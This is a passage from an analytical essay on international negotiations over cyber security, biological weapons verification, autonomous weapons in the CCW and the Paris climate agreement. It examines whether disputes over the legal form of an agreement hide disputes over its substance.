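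The dispute did not prevent voluntary agreement. On 11 July 2025, after four years of work, the second working group adopted by consensus a final report that included a plan for a permanent UN forum on cyber security (Meyer, *Global Cyber Security*, 2026). The General Assembly endorsed the report. The forum, called the Global Mechanism, deals with threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures and help for countries with less capacity. It is to hold a review conference every five years. Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027* (2026) does not list treaty negotiation among the forum's tasks.

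Much of the Global Mechanism's first year went on procedure. At its organisational session on 30 and 31 March 2026, states elected Egriselda López of El Salvador as chair. Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026) records that Russia did not oppose López, but complained that nobody had authorised the "silence procedure" used beforehand, under which a proposal passes unless someone objects by a deadline. Russia and Iran then asked for changes to the agenda to match the agreed mandate exactly. The session ended without final agreement on the agenda or on who would help the chair lead the detailed work, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026).

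The UN Global Mechanism held its first substantive session in New York from 20 to 24 July. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reported that the Russian delegation again pressed for legally binding agreements at the session. The mechanism's two thematic groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December.

The treaty dispute may explain some of the time lost to procedural quarrels, since a government that wants a treaty has reason to watch how an agenda describes the task. But Global Partners Digital (2026), a digital rights organisation, saw the main risk in the consensus rule, which could slow the forum if states read it as requiring unanimity. That risk would exist even if nobody had proposed a treaty. Here too, the dispute over form largely stood in for one over substance, in this case how far governments may control information. There is little sign that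 the treaty dispute displaced other work, because states that disagreed about a treaty kept agreeing to voluntary texts.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no system for checking compliance. Its members tried to add one in the 1990s and settled its legal form before negotiating the details. In 1994, a conference instructed a body called the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding instrument, which later became a draft protocol.

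Agreement on form did not bring agreement on the contents. Ward (2004) argues in *The BWC Protocol* that the mandate was flawed because governments could agree on it only by including everyone's aims. Western countries wanted measures to expose violations. Russia insisted on "definitions of terms and objective criteria", and then proposed that facilities holding less than set quantities of dangerous organisms would count as compliant. A Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the convention merely because it did not know what the words meant. Ward suspected that Russia was protecting an illegal programme.

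Developing countries had obtained a part of the mandate on Article X, which promises cooperation in the peaceful uses of biology. They used it to seek laboratories and other aid, and in 1999 proposed that technical assistance visits replace random inspection visits when there were many requests for help. Iran, India, Pakistan and China also wanted a panel that could overrule national refusals to export biological equipment, and an end to the Australia Group, in which mostly Western states coordinate their export controls. The binding mandate gave these countries a place to demand terms that Western governments would not accept in a binding text.

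By May 2001 the group had a heavily bracketed draft of 343 pages. The chair, Tibor Toth of Hungary, cut it to a 218-page compromise. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support it "even with changes". USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) contains his full statement, which gives unusually detailed reasons.

Mahley mainly compared the protocol with the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspections the United States accepted. The ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of recognisable plants, so governments can declare every plant and inspectors can visit each one regularly. But almost any sizeable biological laboratory could contribute to a weapon, and the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands. Under the protocol, states would have declared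 only some of them, and inspectors would have visited a random sample of those. Most visits would have been to countries unlikely to be making weapons, and would have exposed those countries' defence research and trade secrets.

All three checks point to a dispute over substance. The United States wanted different measures, said no modification would make the protocol's mechanisms work, and belonged to a comparable treaty with binding inspections. At the review conference that winter it proposed mostly voluntary national measures. Legal form played a part, since Mahley also complained that the draft ignored American requirements for Senate ratification, but the United States had already judged the text ineffective.

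It is harder to tell whether the American decision prevented a protocol. Over fifty of the roughly fifty-five states involved had just supported using Toth's text as the basis for a decision, but that is easier than accepting its contents. Ward contends that the talks would have failed anyway, because some governments would have withheld consent until they got their way on exports and aid. Ward writes as an advocate of the Western position and treats several rivals as probable violators, so this prediction deserves some caution.

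The United States then made recovery harder by proposing, on the last day of the review conference, to end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. John Bolton, who led the US delegation, told reporters that the last day is "when you negotiate", according to the Arms Control Association. The convention's members did not seriously return to verification until 2022.

They managed this partly by leaving its legal form open. The mandate of the working group they created that year, reproduced in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), covers "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures". According to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), states chose these words to avoid prejudging later talks. Some delegations argued that no effective verification system could be voluntary. Others thought a binding core might work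 alongside provisions of a different status.

The phrase "legally-binding" was still causing difficulty in 2026. In February, after several governments had proposed changes to a paragraph containing it, a Dutch diplomat consulted the room and concluded that the chair's original wording was the best basis for further work. The United States also wanted to restrict verification to the convention's first two articles, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy existing stocks or divert them to peaceful use. Others wanted it to cover every article, which for some of them included the promise of cooperation, so the old dispute about aid and trade returned as one about scope. In August the American delegation questioned "legally-binding" again, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) lists the phrase among the difficulties in the small group on verification.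 But by the end of the week that group had agreed on almost all the remaining passages, using words from the convention's first article.

The August session ended with only a procedural report, although delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5 percent of the draft text. That figure exaggerates how close they were to finishing, because delegations can withdraw their consent to any part if the whole fails, and the remaining passages included some of the hardest. The unsettled subjects included economic sanctions and trade restrictions, outside contributions to a trust fund, and when the new bodies should decide by consensus. The final session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, the same week as the cyber groups. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reported that Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference,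 warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

Even success in December would not produce a verification system. Delegates broadly agree that next year's review conference should set up another working group on verification. The open wording has helped governments resume talks, but they have postponed the decision that ended the previous talks.

In 2001, disagreements over inspections, exports and aid blocked the rules, and legal form had little to do with it. The present talks involve disputes over both form and substance. Delegates have spent sessions on the words "legally-binding", to a small extent arguing about form in place of substance, but they would still disagree about sanctions and the scope of verification if they deleted those words.

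### Can public positions reveal motives?

All three checks rely on what governments say and do in public, and governments have reasons to mislead. At the Conference on Disarmament, a Russian diplomat answered American criticism of the draft space treaty by saying that diplomats who want to hide their intentions draw attention to other issues. The Americans had just accused Russia of much the same, according to Shephard Media's *US dismisses 'hypocritical' draft space weapons treaty*. An outsider cannot easily decide between them. A sceptic could object that if the stated reasons are a cover, sorting disputes by those reasons does not show what the disputes are really about.

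Recent American policy on biological weapons shows that an announcement may reveal little. In September 2025 President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention with new tools, especially AI. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described this as a meaningful change in rhetoric after decades of tepid American responses to calls for binding verification, and noted that Russia had called the idea "brilliant". But neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan, as The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed* complained. Eleven months after the speech, American delegates in Geneva were questioning the words "legally-binding".

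A government's support for a treaty can be misleading, because it can safely champion one in a forum that cannot pass it. Russia and China said repeatedly that they wanted to discuss their space treaty, but Meyer points out that they would not take it out of the deadlocked Conference on Disarmament. They may have wanted credit for proposing a treaty more than the treaty itself, as Dulles did with "Open Skies".

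Positions also change with governments. The United States blocked negotiations on biological verification in 1991, backed them under President Clinton and ended them in 2001. Ward recounts that the Clinton administration shared its predecessor's doubts about detecting violations, but thought greater openness would deter some of them. An observer applying the checks would have found the government willing to accept binding rules in 1995 but not in 2001.

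This objection limits the checks but doesn't make them useless, because they test whether a government would still refuse if form were settled, not why it refuses. The European space code is direct evidence of such a refusal, since states had agreed it should be voluntary and still could not negotiate it, whatever the critics' motives. The cyber case is nearly as strong, although the 2011 code was an early proposal and Western governments might have accepted a narrower one. For the biological weapons protocol, the second check depends largely on Mahley's word. Nobody had offered Washington the same inspections as a voluntary scheme, so its claim that no version would work was never tested.

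## Leaving legal form open: the autonomous weapons talks

In the talks on space, cyber security and biological weapons, most governments chose a legal form early and defended it for years. In the CCW, they instead asked an expert group in 2023 to write the contents of an instrument on autonomous weapons, and put off deciding whether it would be legally binding. The group agreed on a text on 4 September 2026. Eleven weeks later, the convention's parties could not agree to negotiate a treaty based on it. The talks are the main test of the third premise, that leaving legal form open lets negotiators make progress on the rules.

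### Nine years without a draft

Governments first discussed autonomous weapons in the CCW in 2014, at the first of three yearly expert meetings. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the 2016 review conference then set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Under its early mandates, the group was to discuss the issue and make recommendations, not produce a draft.

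By 2018 the members wanted such different outcomes that the group's report simply listed four options:

1. A legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations.
2. A political declaration of principles, such as the need for human control over the use of force.
3. More discussion of how people work with these machines and how existing law applies, in order to identify good practice.
4. No further legal measures, on the view that international humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought, already covers these weapons.

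The options differed in substance as well as legal form. Only the first included prohibitions, and the fourth amounted to a position that no new rules were needed.

In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which the convention's parties endorsed that November. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. A government could accept all eleven without changing its weapons programmes. At the 2021 review conference many states asked for treaty negotiations, but the parties could reach consensus only on a mandate to "elaborate" possible measures.

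The group went a little further in its May 2023 report, which said that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. It added that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation.

Meanwhile, in February 2023, the US State Department published its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is not legally binding. It reissued the declaration in November with the endorsement of several dozen governments, and the number later passed fifty. Endorsing governments pledge to review weapons for legality, train personnel, reduce unintended bias, test systems throughout their working lives and keep the ability to switch off a system that does not behave as intended. The February version also called for human control over decisions to use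 nuclear weapons, but the November version did not.

Governments could sign the voluntary declaration without first agreeing on a mandate, and it gained its first endorsers within nine months. But Russia and China did not sign, and the declaration bans no weapon. Austria and Belgium endorsed it but kept campaigning for a binding treaty.

Also in November 2023, the CCW's parties gave the expert group its first drafting task. The mandate covered both the elements of an instrument and "other possible measures" (United Nations, 2025). Supporters of a treaty could treat the elements as its first draft. Governments that wanted only good practice could point to the other measures and to the clause that left the instrument's nature open.

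### How the rolling text worked

In the second session of 2024, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined proposals that states had already made into a single draft. He called it a rolling text because he revised it as the talks went on. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) describes how he divided it into boxes, each on one part of a possible instrument. Delegations argued for days over how to describe the weapons and what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" should mean.

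In den Bosch later told a preparatory meeting for the review conference that the text had helped delegations move from "political positioning" to legal, military and technical questions, according to a machine transcript of the meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). As chair, he had reason to praise the method, but his claim has some outside support. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By August 2026 more than 70 had done so, including 66 of the convention's parties, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups that wants a treaty. Most of these states probably wanted a treaty already, but they now had a particular draft they were willing to start from.

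At the top of the December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) lists wording on which the group had "provisionally found consensus", with the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". This condition made it easy to accept a paragraph early, because nobody was committed to it, but it also weakened the method by allowing any delegation to reopen any paragraph in the final week.

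The pressure to remove disputed wording began before then. WILPF, the peace organisation that runs Reaching Critical Will, reported that as the last session approached, a Belgian delegate warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree". UNODA lists five documents after the December version: a new rolling text in June, a draft report in July, two sets of suggestions from the chair and a revised report dated 3 September, the day before the mandate's last session ended.

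### What the group agreed

The group held no formal session on the final Friday morning. In the afternoon the chair "stopped the clock", a diplomatic convention that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and asked delegations to return at half past seven. Officially, the group adopted its report that day, 4 September, but AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to Saturday.

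Paragraph 25 describes an autonomous weapon as one or more weapons and technological components that work together and can identify, select and attack a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The description excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out choose the specific target and time.

If an officer sees four tanks on a hill and launches a munition to strike those four, the munition falls outside the description. If it instead patrols a valley for an hour and strikes any tank it finds, it is covered, because it chooses which tanks to hit. Before the adoption, in a session the United Nations transcribed, In den Bosch put on record that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the personnel have identified themselves, such as a particular formation, not a category from which the system chooses. He added that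 the test is what a system can do, and that the group had declined proposals to base it on what the system was designed to do.

The legal scholar Aurel Sari thinks the description leaves important questions unresolved. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari notes that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which limited the description to parts a weapon needs in order to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without the data. The chair told delegations that the new phrase, "operating together", has the same meaning. Sari doubts this, because different parts of a network of sensors and launchers may work together from one attack to the next. A sensor that *could* feed data to an autonomous weapon might then count as part of one, and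 a state might have to review its legality as it would a new weapon's. The looser phrase was part of how delegations reached agreement, but it may cover more equipment than the old wording did.

The rest of the text concerns the use of the weapons. The fullest published summary is in Japanese, in 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a news report that also covers the review conference's final document. Under the agreed elements, states are to:

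- operate the weapons under responsible human command and control;
- set appropriate limits on the scale of an operation, the types of target, its duration and its area;
- be able to stop or disable a weapon where feasible;
- guard against bias in data and AI models, and against automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine's judgement too readily.

The group had already agreed in 2019 that responsibility for using the weapons cannot pass to a machine. The limits on target, time and area had also appeared in the 2023 report. The description of the weapons and much of the detail on control and testing were new.

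Türkiye's delegate said the country would join the consensus on the "clear understanding" that the elements did not determine the nature of any future instrument and created no new obligations. Türkiye read the word "must" in several paragraphs as restating duties that states already had under the treaties they had joined. It also repeated its view that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. At least one opponent of a treaty thus accepted the text because its legal form was open, but as a "technical reference", while Austria saw the same elements as the basis for a treaty.

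### What the text lost

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, assessed the July draft in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It considered the draft already a "strong and sufficient basis" for treaty negotiations and urged states to keep it intact, but it also identified two serious gaps. One was the lack of a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk unlawful attacks, for example on wounded or surrendering soldiers.

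The other gap was a limit restricting the weapons to "military objectives by nature", which was in the rolling text as recently as December 2025 but had been removed by July. Tanks, radars and warships are military by nature. A civilian bus may become a lawful target while it carries troops, but it stops being one when it returns to civilian use, and a machine might not detect the change. The limit would have kept autonomous weapons from attacking objects like the bus.

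The July draft prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires. The ICRC had singled out this prohibition as one to preserve. In November it told the review conference that a ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was missing from the final text. Overall, it judged that the group had failed to agree on the content of any prohibitions or restrictions and had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law.

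That sounds harsher than the chair's account, which listed prohibitions among the agreed elements. The two are compatible if those prohibitions already existed, as Türkiye maintained. A government could still find it useful to have the rules for applying existing law to a new kind of weapon set out in one place, but the group added little that a commander did not already have to obey.

Austria's delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that the outcome was "quite below our expectations". The delegate said that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. The delegate did not name those delegations, but Løvold blames the United States and Russia in an account of the autumn talks. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch agreed that the report understated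 the group's progress, but still thought it enough to begin negotiations.

### Three proposals and a vote

The expert group left the next step to the review conference, which had to choose between several mandates. The United States argued in a working paper of 4 November that a non-binding document was best because governments could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians if armed forces used them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The last argument is about substance, so the American preference for guidelines was not only about legal form.

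The seven states, including Austria, Belgium and Brazil, instead wanted a protocol negotiated within a year. They argued that states should settle the remaining issues during negotiations rather than repeat the same discussion. Ambassador Schialer's proposal gave the negotiators a second year.

| | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report to the 2031 review conference | 10 a year for five years | Settled: voluntary |
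| Seven states | Protocol | Draft to the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 | Settled: binding |
| Schialer | Protocol | Draft to the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year for two years | Settled: binding |
| Decision adopted | Instrument, "without prejudging its nature" | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year for two years | Open, with a recommendation due in 2028 |

The adopted decision took Schialer's deadline and the number of days per year in the American proposal, so it gives the group twenty days in all, fewer than under any of the three proposals.

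States can vote in the UN General Assembly, unlike in the CCW, and a large majority there supported negotiations. On 29 October one of the Assembly's committees adopted a resolution by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China abstained. The resolution, as Løvold quotes it, called on the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", but did not specify whether the instrument should be binding.

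The vote therefore does not show that 163 states wanted a treaty. JURIST reported that, during the review conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The two figures measure different things, and some of the other states may not have stated a position. Still, the gap of 65 suggests that leaving legal form open attracts governments that have not committed to a treaty.

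### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, but Russia blocked its agenda, and the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. The mandate talks went ahead anyway, largely in private. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reconstructs the successive drafts. Løvold favours a treaty and relied partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but the last draft in this account agrees with the decision the parties adopted.

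Early in the week a clear majority backed Schialer's mandate to negotiate a protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening all of its operative parts were in square brackets. Some delegations wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", the verbs of the 2023 mandate. Others wanted "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol". Under a new sentence in the same paragraph, the rules would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary", so substance was now in dispute as well as legal form.

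On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol" that would "specify" and "codify" existing law and develop further rules "where appropriate". According to Løvold, nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was, since the CCW is itself a framework for protocols. Overnight, the treaty's supporters made a series of concessions. The text first reverted to a plain "protocol", then changed to an instrument mixing binding and voluntary provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then to a similar mixture without that presumption.

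At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", and it no longer specified a legal form. Russia still refused, reportedly objecting to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

The two o'clock draft was close to a direct test of whether Russia's objection was to a treaty. Russia's opponents had offered to leave the form open, and Russia still would not accept a text that promised restrictions of any kind. This fits its delegate's statement to the preparatory meeting in September that Russia saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions". However, the Russian head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had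 given no instructions that would allow "negotiations" of any kind. The refusal may therefore have been partly due to his instructions about that word, but the objection to "prohibitions and restrictions" was unrelated to it.

The American position in those last hours is less clear. Løvold names Russia as the state that held out against the two o'clock text but does not report whether the United States would have accepted it.

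The change of verb may matter less than it seemed that night. The UN committee that wrote the 2024 cybercrime convention had a mandate to "elaborate" it, but that mandate also included the word "convention". The CCW decision does not mention a treaty, so a government can attend every session for two years without accepting that it is negotiating one.

### What the decision requires

In the final document, as 日本時事新聞 summarises it, the parties endorse the elements of September 2026 and ask the expert group to use them in writing an instrument. The instrument is to set out the principles and requirements of humanitarian law that apply to autonomous weapons, and ways to carry them out. The group must also consider whether states need to codify the law and develop it further. In its report, the group is to recommend a legal form, including whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding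 protocol.

The group will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. Its chair is to brief the convention's parties at their meeting of 10 to 12 November 2027, and the group's report is due at their 2028 meeting. The group must adopt the report by consensus, so the states that resisted a protocol in 2026 can also block a recommendation for one in 2028.

The group's mandates show some movement. In 2021 it was to elaborate "possible measures", in 2023 to formulate "elements of an instrument", and from 2027 it is to write the instrument itself. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that the parties had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026).

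### Two instruments that got their legal force late

Governments have left legal form open before, with better results. In December 2003 the UN General Assembly set up a working group to negotiate an instrument for tracing illegal small arms back through the countries that had made and exported them. It did not say whether the instrument would be binding. The working group, chaired by Anton Thalmann of Switzerland, finished in June 2005 after three two-week sessions, about as many meeting days as the autonomous weapons group used to write its elements.

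Many European, African and Latin American governments wanted a treaty, but the United States and others did not. In the end, the group settled on a politically binding instrument that left out ammunition, which several governments had wanted to include. The General Assembly adopted it that December.

The tracing instrument is nevertheless quite exact. States undertake to have weapons marked when they are made, to keep manufacturing records for at least thirty years, and to respond to tracing requests. Deciding the legal form late did not reduce these rules to general principles. But governments disagreed less about tracing than they do about autonomous weapons. Most of them want to know where a trafficked rifle came from, and marking it does not put an army at a military disadvantage. An instrument on autonomous weapons would restrain weapons that governments' own armed forces are developing.

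A closer comparison is the CCW's own work on explosive remnants of war, the unexploded shells and bombs left behind after fighting. In December 2002 the parties told a group of experts to "negotiate an instrument" on the subject, without specifying a protocol. In November 2003 they adopted a protocol, the convention's most recent. Like the autonomous weapons talks, these negotiations took place in the CCW, required consensus and began with legal form open, but they produced a binding treaty in less than a year.

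Many of this protocol's duties apply only "where feasible", and its measures to make munitions more reliable before use are voluntary. It also deals mostly with clearing up after a war, which restricts armed forces less than rules on how they may attack. Even so, the case shows that consensus talks that leave legal form open can still produce a binding text.

### Did deferral or consensus thin the rules?

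Supporters of deferral can credit it with the CCW group's first agreement, in more than a decade of talks, on what autonomous weapons are. It did not produce the group's first agreed text, since the group had agreed on principles in 2019 and conclusions in 2023. The group was unlikely to agree on what the weapons were under a mandate to write a treaty, and attempts to get such a mandate failed in 2021 and 2026. Türkiye's statement is the clearest evidence that some governments joined the agreement only because the elements did not commit them to a treaty.

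Critics reply that states agreed easily because the rules were weak. Drafts included a limit to objects that are military by nature and a ban on weapons with unpredictable effects, but both were dropped. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign organisation that wants a treaty, called the November decision an "empty agreement". The evidence on content mostly supports the critics, but it does not show that leaving legal form open weakened the rules. The consensus rule was in force throughout and could have had the same effect.

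If leaving legal form open had weakened the rules, a text that was voluntary from the start should have been stronger, because governments would have had less to fear from it. The American declaration of 2023 is a rough test of this. The United States chose a voluntary form and only willing states signed, yet the declaration also contains no prohibitions on autonomous weapons, and its nuclear provision was removed before its wider release. This suggests that the weak rules reflect what major military powers are willing to accept, and that a different mandate would not have changed them much.

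Those preferences prevailed because of the consensus rule, even though most states wanted a stronger text. A few delegations could remove paragraphs in the last week because the others needed their agreement to adopt any report. In the General Assembly, the same few states were outvoted 163 to 5. A majority vote in the CCW would probably have produced a mandate to negotiate, though the result would not have bound the states that voted against it. Governments that wanted treaties on landmines and cluster munitions accepted that limit and negotiated them outside the CCW. Løvold now expects supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons to do the same.

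Leaving legal form open may itself have done some harm. A government that does not know whether a text will become a treaty has to read every sentence as if it might, and will cut anything it could not accept as law. Negotiators also cannot win its agreement to a strict rule by promising that the text will be voluntary, because nobody has the authority to make that promise. On the last night in Geneva, delegates tried to make such a trade with an instrument that would be only partly binding, but they had just a few hours and no draft that separated the binding rules from the voluntary ones. The expert group will have twenty days to try again, starting on 1 March 2027.

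## Binding some provisions and not others: the climate talks

The Paris Agreement of 2015 combines binding and non-binding provisions, the compromise that delegates in Geneva attempted in one night. Climate negotiators reached it after two decades in which they had tried binding targets for a few countries and voluntary pledges for many more.

### Binding targets for a few

The first climate treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, opened for signature at the 1992 Rio conference. Governments had failed to agree on a forest treaty there and settled for a non-binding statement of principles on forests. According to Bodansky's *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*, the legal force of developed countries' emission targets was perhaps the hardest issue in the climate negotiations. The drafters put the targets in the treaty but worded them as an aim, so that no country would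 break the law by missing them.

The issue returned in 1995, when the convention's parties held their first annual conference in Berlin. The Berlin Mandate called for a further treaty but left open whether its targets would be binding. It also ruled out new commitments for developing countries. A year later in Geneva, a large majority supported binding targets for developed countries. In December 1997 the parties adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which included such targets.

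The protocol took another seven years to enter into force, and its targets then covered only about a quarter of the world's emissions. The United States signed but never ratified it. Five months before Kyoto, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that bound developed countries but not developing ones in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The senators objected to who had to act and what it would cost, though both would have worried them less in a voluntary agreement. Canada ratified the protocol, but its emissions rose far above its target, and in December 2011 it announced that it would withdraw.

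### Copenhagen

Kyoto's first targets ran only until 2012. In 2007 the parties met in Bali and began talks on what should follow, without specifying the legal form of the outcome. Many people nevertheless expected a treaty from the Copenhagen conference of December 2009. Instead, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa worked out a political agreement, the Copenhagen Accord, on the last day. The full conference only "took note" of it, because a handful of countries objected.

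The lack of a treaty explains much of the disappointment, but probably little of the failure to agree on larger cuts. Developing countries wanted to keep Kyoto's division, under which only developed countries had binding targets. The United States would not accept binding limits that left out China and other large emerging economies. The two sides also disagreed about money and how far outsiders could check what developing countries did. The argument over whether to keep or replace Kyoto was therefore largely about which countries must act.

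The conference in Cancún the next year provides some evidence for this. The parties formally adopted the main elements of the Copenhagen Accord as conference decisions, which were not legally binding either, and governments and observers widely celebrated the result. Bodansky attributes the different reception to expectations, which had moved closer to what was achievable.

Legal form also did not determine how much countries offered. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, note that the pledges countries submitted after Copenhagen fell far short of the Accord's goal of limiting warming to 2°C. A treaty containing the same pledges would have fallen equally short. According to Bodansky, far fewer countries would arguably have made pledges if these had been binding. This can't be tested, but the countries that had refused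 binding targets under Kyoto had given no sign of changing their minds.

### An ambiguous mandate

The parties tried again in Durban in December 2011. The European Union, the United States, the small island states and the poorest countries wanted a mandate to negotiate a new legal agreement. India in particular insisted on keeping open the option of a decision by the annual conference; such decisions generally have no legal force. After more than 36 hours of overtime, the delegates agreed to develop "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force".

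A protocol or another legal instrument would clearly be a treaty, but "an agreed outcome with legal force" had no accepted meaning. The European Union could take "legal force" to mean a treaty. India could argue that a conference decision would be enough if it recorded measures that had legal force in each country's domestic law. The Durban mandate was much clearer about who must act, since the outcome was to apply to all parties. It thus abandoned Kyoto's most contested feature while leaving legal form for later.

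The negotiators worked for about three years without deciding what kind of document they were writing. In Warsaw in 2013, the parties invited every country to prepare its own climate plan (a nationally determined contribution) "without prejudice to the legal nature of the contributions". Because each country would choose its own target, a treaty could no longer impose one.

The parties then had to consider legal form because the 1992 convention requires the text of a new protocol to be circulated six months before the conference that adopts it. In February 2015 legal experts met informally at Mont Pèlerin in Switzerland. Bodansky, who helped organise the meeting, reports that virtually everyone there thought only a treaty would satisfy the Durban mandate. The drafts already contained the final clauses typical of a treaty. In *The legal form of the Paris climate agreement*, the journalist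 Simon Evans (2015) reports that officials were telling him the same by that November. The parties never formally decided on a treaty, and India's earlier objection was not a major issue in Paris.

The climate talks are better evidence for leaving legal form open than the autonomous weapons talks have yet produced. The parties drafted with legal form unsettled, adopted a treaty within four years of the mandate, and did not abandon the main bargain when they realised that the text would be binding. But the bargain was easy to put in a treaty because governments had already given up internationally agreed targets. In Raustiala's terms, they had traded substance for legal form. The Durban wording had also narrowed the choice more than the CCW's mandate does, since all three options involved some kind of legal force. The dispute over form continued, but it moved from the agreement as a whole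 to individual provisions.

### The Paris Agreement, provision by provision

The parties adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015. It is a treaty under international law, although its title contains neither "treaty" nor "protocol". Bodansky works out the legal effect of each provision from its wording, and rejects some commentators' conclusion that the agreement is voluntary because it lacks sanctions.

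Besides the binding "shall" and the weaker "should", the drafters used "will" and "aim", which usually express an expectation or a goal. The subject of the sentence also matters. "Each Party shall" clearly places a duty on every country, whereas "Parties shall" may describe something countries must do together.

| Provision | What it covers | Wording | Usual reading in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4.1 | Global emissions to peak as soon as possible, then fall to net zero | "Parties aim to" | Shared goal |
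| Article 4.2, first sentence | Preparing, submitting and maintaining a national plan | "Each Party shall" | Binding on each country |
| Article 4.2, second sentence | Domestic measures aimed at achieving the plan's objectives | "Parties shall pursue" | Binding to pursue measures, not to meet the target |
| Article 4.4 | Economy-wide targets for developed countries | "should" | Recommendation |
| Article 4.9 | A new plan every five years | "Each Party shall" | Binding on each country |
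| Article 9.1 | Money for developing countries | "shall", continuing existing obligations | Binding, but no new duty to pay |
| Article 13.7 | Regular reports on emissions and on progress towards the target | "Each Party shall" | Binding on each country |

Negotiators argued at length over the second sentence of Article 4.2. The European Union wanted to be able to describe national targets as legally binding. The United States, China and India had already rejected binding targets of the Kyoto type, which ruled out a duty to "achieve" national targets. The European Union therefore proposed a duty to "implement" national plans, which would have required effort but not success. The United States thought this too close to a duty to achieve the targets. Evans quotes the lawyer Farhana Yamin as saying that "implement" was "really problematic" for both the United States and China. The final text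 requires countries only to "pursue" measures that aim at their plans' objectives.

The Paris Agreement binds governments most tightly where it requires them to show others what they are doing. On Bodansky's reading, a country that promises to cut its emissions by 40 percent by 2030 and manages only 25 percent has not broken the agreement by missing the target. It would be in breach if it stopped reporting its emissions, even if it had achieved the full 40 percent.

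The mixed form also allowed the parties to make binding rules after 2015 without negotiating another treaty. Conference decisions generally have no legal force, but several articles of the agreement require countries to act in accordance with them. For example, Article 4.9 refers to the decision adopted with the agreement, which set a deadline for submitting each new plan of nine to twelve months before the relevant conference. That deadline became binding when the agreement entered into force. The parties agreed further rules in 2018, including on the information a country must supply with its plan.

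### "Shall" and "should" in Article 4.4

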